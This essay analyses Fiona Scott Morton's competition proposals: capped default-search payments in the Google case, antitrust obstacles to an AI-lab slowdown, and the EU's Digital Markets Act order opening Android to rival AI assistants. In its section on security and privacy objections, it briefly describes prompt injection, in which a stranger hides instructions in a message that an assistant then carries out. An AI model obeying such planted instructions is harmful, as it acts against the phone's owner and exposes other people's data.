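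The example is a phone maker whose customers bring in \$100 million of search revenue a year and which now gets Apple's rate of 36 percent. The percentages for Google in the table come from the article or follow from its figures, and the rest is invented.

| Arrangement | From Google | From a rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today: 36% on every phone | \$36m | none | \$36m |
| Limit on devices only: Google pays 72% on half and gets the rest free | \$36m | none | \$36m |
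| Pay for Half, no rival deal | \$20m | none | \$20m |
| Pay for Half, rival earns as much per phone as Google and pays 40% | \$20m | \$20m | \$40m |
| Pay for Half, rival earns half as much per phone and pays 40% | \$20m | \$10m | \$30m |

The second row shows why the revenue share needs a limit. Without that limit, Google could pay the phone maker double the rate on half of its phones in return for an unspoken promise to keep Google on the rest. With both limits in place, the phone maker needs \$16 million from a rival to earn what it does today. That is 32 percent of the revenue from the rival's half of the phones if the rival earns as much per phone as Google, and 64 percent if it earns half as much.

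But the phone maker might sign with a rival for much less. Once the cap applies, it has lost the \$16 million whatever it does, so any offer that outweighs the annoyance to its customers is worth accepting.

A 40 percent cap leaves a loophole for companies that now receive less than Apple. If Google pays a phone maker 20 percent on every phone, it could instead pay 40 percent on half of them, and the maker would receive as much as before. The unspoken promise would then work again. Cooper and colleagues say the court should lower the cap if it proves too generous, but the court would probably need to set a lower cap for such companies from the start.

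### The case against limiting payments

The main objection to Pay for Half is lost income. At Apple's rate, Google's \$20 billion payment implies about \$56 billion of search revenue, so under Pay for Half Google could pay at most about \$11 billion. Few companies could afford to make up the other \$9 billion a year. Apple might decide that a small payment wasn't worth irritating its customers with a less popular search engine, and leave Google on all its phones. Google would then keep its users and save \$9 billion. Mozilla is in a weaker position than Apple because it depends on Google for most of its income and has no phones to sell.

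Users could also undo the remedy by switching from a rival's preinstalled search engine to Google in their phone's settings, and Google would gain those users without paying for them. The court's findings about defaults suggest that many would not switch, but people may be more likely to change a default they dislike.

Google's other defence is that AI has already made search competitive. Its lawyers argued at the remedies trial that only small concessions were needed, and after the ruling the company said that competition was "intense", according to Tech Policy Press' *The Limits of Antitrust Remedies in the Google Search Case*. But Google searches grew by more than 20 percent in 2024 to about 14 billion a day, 373 times as many as ChatGPT's, according to a study cited by Brookings. Many more people use chatbots now, but the figures suggest that early chatbots added to search more than they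 replaced it.

The two objections partly cancel out. Scott Morton and Heidhues point out that if AI companies are already strong competitors in search, they can start paying for defaults, so partners will not be short of income for long. But AI companies might instead win users through their own apps and never need to buy a default. Google would then face competition, but Mozilla would still lose that income. This seems the most serious difficulty for Pay for Half. Whether it arises depends on how much AI companies would pay to be the default, which nobody has tested.

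The proposal also has a legal problem. Cooper and colleagues say that the court and the parties treated a payment ban as all or nothing, and appeals courts usually give trial judges considerable freedom over remedies. The appeals judges are therefore more likely to send the question back to Mehta than to impose a cap themselves. He has said he may reconsider payments "if competition is not substantially restored", so he could also take up a cap later on his own.

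### The dispute over an AI slowdown

In 2026 some AI companies asked for more freedom from antitrust law. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for rivals to be allowed to coordinate a slower pace of development because of safety concerns. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) had already described concern inside the labs that working together could attract antitrust scrutiny, and in June Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

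American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the justification. They judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition. Two labs that share details of a dangerous flaw have a good chance under that rule. A promise by the leading labs to hold back new models for six months looks much more like a cartel that limits output. Courts may not accept safety as a defense, because in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* notes, however, that some Supreme Court opinions have been more lenient towards self-regulation by professions.

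The request met a hostile reception. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. According to a Law360 headline, the administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Other critics agreed, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable even if the companies are sincere, because slower AI development would also save the leading companies money and could protect their lead.

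Others think existing law leaves room for genuine safety work. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says companies have more room for it than the debate suggests. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and the most common view was that guidance from the agencies would help. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

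Such letters do not bind private plaintiffs, who can sue for three times their losses. A lawsuit already claims that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally agreed to slow down, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

Scott Morton answers the companies' request in her ProMarket article, *States Can Facilitate an AI Slowdown Without the Federal Government*. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) similarly argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that state governments can let AI companies coordinate on safety without breaking federal antitrust law.

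The established basis for such a power is state-action immunity. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court held that federal antitrust law does not stop a state from replacing competition with regulation. Private companies share this immunity if the state has clearly adopted that policy and actively supervises what they do. In 2015 the Court denied immunity to North Carolina's dental board, which practising dentists controlled, because the state had not supervised the board's campaign against cheaper teeth-whitening services.

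For an AI slowdown, then, state officials would have to review the labs' agreement and be able to veto or change it, which requires people who understand frontier models. Passing a law that left the labs to work out the terms would not be enough. With that supervision, the companies would have a defence under federal antitrust law against both private lawsuits and the federal agencies. They would still face the antitrust laws of other states and countries, and Congress could take away the states' power to protect such agreements. The companies may even be helping Congress to do that. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout says that they are also asking for federal law to override state AI laws.

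A supervised slowdown could still help the strongest firms. If the leading labs stopped competing to release better models, they would compete more on price and distribution, and Google has the advantage in distribution. A state that shared Scott Morton's worries about Google would therefore have to consider both who gained from the agreement and whether it made AI safer.

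## How does she want Europe to keep phones open to rival AI assistants?

Scott Morton wants European regulators to make Google and Apple give rival AI assistants the same access to phones that their own assistants have. She thinks the EU already has the right law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022, which places fixed duties on the largest digital platforms, called gatekeepers. In July 2026 the European Commission used the DMA to order Google to open Android to rival assistants. The order is close to what she supported, though weaker in some respects. Google has asked a court to annul it.

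Scott Morton made her case in her Bruegel paper, written shortly before the final order. She starts from single-homing, which means using only one phone. An assistant that works badly on that phone can't compete for its owner, however good the underlying model is. Nearly all phones in Europe run Apple's iOS or Google's Android. Article 6(7) of the DMA requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free and effective interoperability with the operating-system features that its own services use, so that rivals' products can work with those features.

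### Booking a taxi by voice

Suppose a woman who is cooking tells her phone to book a taxi to the restaurant a friend suggested in a message. The assistant has to hear her, find the address, book the ride and do all this quickly. The Commission's draft measures of April 2026 sorted the Android features an assistant needs into four groups, which roughly match these four requirements.

Invocation is how a user calls up an assistant. The wake word "Hey Google" works at any time because a dedicated processor in the phone listens for it, and Google had closed that processor to other companies. Google had also reserved the long press on the home button for Gemini and its Circle to Search tool, which can then read what is on the screen. The draft required Google to open the long press to rivals, let them register their own wake words on the processor, and let several wake words work at once. A user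 could then use one assistant for taxis and another for translation, and Google would find it harder to control a single default as it did in search.

Context is the information the assistant needs, in this case the friend's message. Android has a central tool for searching the data that apps store on the phone, but only the default assistant can use it. There can be only one default, so a rival has to replace Gemini to use the tool. The draft would have let several assistants use it at once and see whatever Google's own apps share with Gemini. Scott Morton stresses those apps because Gmail, Calendar, Maps and Drive hold so much useful information.

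Actions are what the assistant does in other apps. The taxi app can offer assistants a ready-made command for booking a ride, or the assistant can work through the app's screens as a person would. Android has tools for both methods, but only Gemini could use them. The draft let rivals use them too, under the user's supervision.

Resources are the computing power and models on the phone. Using them can save time and keep personal data off the internet. Scott Morton writes that Google reserves the Android service that runs its small Gemini Nano model for its own use. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* gives a milder account, in which other developers can already use such models but need a guarantee of equal performance. Rivals could also run their own models on the phone and keep working in the background while the user cooks.

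She thinks this last group may be the hardest to regulate because phones differ so much. An assistant designed for an expensive phone will disappoint users on a cheap one even if Google gives it full access. She accepts this as ordinary product variety that users will learn about.

### Why permission to install an app is not enough

Anyone can already install a rival assistant as an ordinary app, but Scott Morton has seen platform owners grant access in ways that changed very little. Android allowed people to get apps from outside Google's store, but in her view Google made those routes effectively useless. She also says Google's European choice screens, which ask people to pick a search engine, are unhelpful. In other cases, platforms wore users down with warnings and requests for permission.

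The draft therefore included a duty of equal effectiveness. A rival's connection to the phone must work as well as Google's own, including in how fast data arrives, how recent it is and how often the user has to consent. If users consent once to let Gemini read their messages, a rival's users shouldn't have to click through four warnings. Google must also provide this access for free. Otherwise it could charge rivals for every taxi they booked, while any fee it charged Gemini would only move money within the company.

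This approach goes back to a 2023 article she wrote with six co-authors, including Dinielli and Heidhues, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. They called it "equitable interoperability", meaning that rivals get access equivalent to the gatekeeper's own, and described it in their title as a "supertool" for governing platforms.

The measures set a price of zero for access, although she writes that they do not "impose prices". If Google has to share each new function with rivals for free as soon as its own services get it, inventing one is worth less to Google, a drawback her paper does not address. The effect may be small, since Google also earns money from Android through search and its app store, but it still gives Google a reason to delay new functions in Europe.

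Equal access also doesn't stop phone makers from selling the default position. The Commission confirms that they may preinstall apps, choose the defaults and charge for default placement. Google could therefore pay a manufacturer to make Gemini the preset assistant, even on a fully open phone. This is a large gap, since she attributes much of Google's power in search to default payments.

### Rules in advance or lawsuits afterwards

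Scott Morton prefers fixed rules mainly because antitrust cases are so slow. For example, the Commission fined Google in 2018 for the terms on which Android phone makers had to preinstall its apps, but the final appeal ended only in July 2026, when the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld a fine of about €4.1 billion in *Google Android* (2026). Google had to change its practices while it appealed, but she considers the long effort to restore competition in search largely a failure.

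Under the DMA, the Commission doesn't have to prove that closing a particular feature harmed competition. It opened the proceedings on Android and AI on 27 January 2026 and finished them in less than six months. Users will wait longer, because most of the new access is due by August 2027, nearly three and a half years after Google's duty to comply with Article 6(7) began in March 2024. That is quick compared with the 2018 case, but it may still be too slow if Scott Morton is right to warn that AI could tip "in the very near future".

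### What the Commission ordered

The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) describes two binding decisions adopted on 16 July 2026. One covers Android, which about 60 percent of EU mobile users have, and the other covers Google's search data. The Android decision keeps the four groups of features and the duties to provide free and equally effective access. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) compares this decision with the April draft and finds that Google won several concessions.

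| | April draft | July decision |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 13 | 11 by the Commission's count, 12 by Wolters Kluwer's |
| Main deadline | 1 January 2027 for many features | 1 August 2027 |
| Wake words | January and July 2027 | August 2027, and August 2028 for several at once |
| Most sensitive features | Google may set eligibility criteria | Google may require certification for five features |
| Progress reports | Public versions of all | Public version of the final report on features, others only if the Commission asks |
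| Technical method | Often a specified software connection that outsiders can test | More often only the result |

The shorter list of features matters little. Proactive suggestions, for example, no longer have their own heading, but the Commission includes them under another one.

Certification matters much more. In the taxi example, a rival could answer to its wake word without a certificate, but it might need one to search the friend's messages through Android's central tool and to book the ride. Google must publish final terms by 1 May 2027, and each assessment must take no more than four weeks. The Commission says independent third parties will certify apps along with Google, but Wolters Kluwer points out that Google approves those certifiers, can revoke a certificate and appoints the body that hears appeals. Some conditions are also vague, such as being "adequately hardened against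 key agentic risks".

The Commission was stricter with Apple in an earlier decision under Article 6(7), which held that a gatekeeper must not have discretion over which companies benefit. (Scott Morton's paper calls the Android measures the first under this article, but the Apple decision came first.) The Commission may have concluded that software that can act inside a person's other apps is riskier than the connected devices at issue in the Apple case.

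Scott Morton predicted that the measures would prevent a monopoly in AI services if the Commission finalised and enforced them "as drafted". It did not finalise them as drafted, and a slow or fussy certification process would give rivals only the nominal access she warns about. The four-week limit helps only if the Commission checks how Google applies the criteria. These proceedings can't lead to fines, so the Commission would have to open a separate case to punish a breach.

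The search-data decision more directly addresses her worry that rivals cannot learn from users. From January 2027 Google must share anonymised data with other search engines, including chatbots that offer search. According to BTW Media, the data covers queries, rankings, clicks and views, and recipients may use it only to develop and improve search services. Google can charge for it under a formula the Commission has set. The decision doesn't require Google to share people's conversations with Gemini, which are the data Scott Morton discusses in her argument about tipping.

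On 28 September 2026 Google asked the EU's General Court to annul the Android decision in full or in part, Digital Policy Alert reports. Filing the case does not by itself suspend Google's duties. Apple lost a related case in July 2026, when the General Court dismissed its challenge to its gatekeeper status for iOS and the App Store, according to SCL's *General Court backs Apple gatekeeper designation under the DMA* (2026). Apple had argued that Article 6(7) was disproportionate and interfered with its right to property, the Free Software Foundation Europe's *Legal Corner* (2026) explains. Google can still argue that the specific measures in the Android decision go too far.

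### Apple's agreement with Google

None of this opens the iPhone to rival AI assistants. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next AI models would be based on Google's Gemini. Scott Morton, drawing on public reports, writes that Google becomes Apple's "preferred cloud provider" for AI and supplies a custom version of Gemini with a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Apple can use that version to train smaller models that run on its devices. Apple reportedly pays about \$1 billion a year, and perhaps \$5 billion in total.

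She doubts that this price means much, because Google could return the whole AI fee by raising its search payments to Apple by about 5 percent. Google would then in effect be paying Apple to use Gemini, much as it pays to be the default search engine. She has no evidence that this has happened, and she admits that outsiders know too little about the contract to judge its effects.

She wants a separate investigation because the Android decision cannot apply to a contract between Google and Apple. If that contract closes iOS to other AI companies, they could lose both main routes to European phone users. Her paper says in its introduction that an investigation "is needed", but in its conclusion only that one "may be necessary".

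Article 6(7) already deals with part of the problem by requiring Apple to offer rivals any iPhone feature that Siri can use, whoever made the model Siri runs on. An investigation could also establish whether the contract restricts Apple's dealings with other AI companies. The agreement may be less dangerous than the old search deal, because Scott Morton reports that Apple says it will discard the personal data after Gemini has used it. If so, Google may learn little from iPhone users' requests, and the feedback loop she fears would be weaker in this case.

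Apple introduced its new assistant, Siri AI, on 8 June 2026 and said the assistant would not ship in the EU with that autumn's software for iPhones and iPads. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act and said that regulators had accepted none of its proposals. One was a "Trusted System Agent", a software go-between that would give other assistants secure access to the same functions as Siri. The Commission replied that Apple had offered few details and really wanted an exemption, according to MacRumors' *Tim Cook Holds 'Constructive' Talks With EU Over Siri AI Launch* (2026). An official said the plan would have let Siri become entrenched for at least two years before others could compete.

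Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, discussed the matter with the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, on 30 June, and an EU spokesperson said work was continuing. Apple released iOS 27 in September. Scott Morton expects Apple to give way before long, because it could lose European customers to Android phones with a choice of good assistants. But rival assistants aren't due to get their new access to Android until August 2027, so that pressure will be weak for a while. In the meantime, some Europeans go without a product they want, and hundreds wrote to EU officials to complain.

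### The security and privacy objections

Google says the July decisions could undermine users' privacy, safety and security by exposing sensitive data and system functions to other companies, as TechCentral.ie's *EU forces Google to open up Android and its search engine* reports. Apple makes a similar argument, and its proposal for Europe would have limited the data assistants could reach, according to Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026).

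Scott Morton answers the privacy argument by saying that people who install an assistant are asking it to read their email and check their bank balance. She adds that Apple has already in effect let Google provide AI services to iPhone users, and that Apple could set standards for other companies that want access. She writes that these points together "effectively" demolish the privacy argument.

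That is too strong, because using Google's model under Apple's control is different from letting another company's assistant read a phone's contents and send them to its own servers. The phone owner's consent doesn't cover the friend who sent the restaurant's address, since she never agreed to share her messages with an AI company. An assistant that reads messages and acts on them is also open to a new kind of attack, in which a stranger hides instructions in a message and the assistant carries them out.

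But Gemini and Siri face that attack too, so the risk doesn't justify reserving these functions for Google's and Apple's own assistants. Her best reply is her point about standards, because a security test that applied equally to Gemini and its rivals would deal with much of the danger without protecting Google. Much then depends on who runs the test, so Google's role in certification is awkward for both sides. Apple's position is weaker because it planned to offer Siri AI in the EU on Macs, which also hold people's email and files.

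### Would open phones bring AI investment to Europe?

Scott Morton also presents the DMA as industrial policy. She cites Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which found that 61 percent of global funding for AI start-ups goes to American companies, 17 percent to Chinese companies and 6 percent to EU companies. She reasons that if start-ups are sure of reaching European phone users, they can expect more customers and their investors can expect higher returns. In the United States, which has no comparable rule, Google could shut them out, so ambitious founders would move to Europe.

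The first part of this is plausible, because a company that makes an assistant for Polish or Portuguese speakers is a better investment if the assistant can do everything Gemini can. The claim that founders will move is much weaker, because the rule protects any company that serves European users, wherever it is based. A start-up in San Francisco gets the same access to a phone in Warsaw as one in Paris. OpenAI and Anthropic get that access too, and they have far more money to take advantage of it.

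The funding gap has other causes too. In Scott Morton's summary, Draghi blamed Europe's failure to commercialise its research and a single market still too fragmented for companies to grow. American start-ups attracted ten times as much money as European ones even though they had no right of access to phones, so such a right can hardly be the main thing investors look for. She suggests that Australia, Brazil, Japan and South Korea may want to copy the EU's rule. That would help new AI companies everywhere but reduce any advantage of being in Europe.

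### Should the DMA cover AI and cloud computing directly?

The Android decision affects Gemini only through the phone's operating system. The Google services that the Commission named as gatekeeper services in 2023 included search, Android, Chrome and YouTube, but not Gemini or Google's cloud business. The DMA allows the Commission to designate virtual assistants and cloud services. In the Bruegel paper, Scott Morton asks for more decisions under Article 6(7) and proper enforcement, but does not call for either designation.

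Direct coverage could address problems that open phones do not. If millions of people let one assistant book their taxis, its owner could steer those fares to a partner or to its own service. Access to Android's home button also does not help an AI developer in its dealings with a big cloud company it depends on.

However, her case for early rules does not transfer easily from phones to AI models, since several strong companies compete and people can use more than one assistant. Fixed duties imposed now would fall on companies that may not keep their lead, and officials would have to write those duties for products that change every few months. The argument for covering cloud computing is stronger because it looks more like phones, with a few large suppliers and customers who may find it costly to leave.
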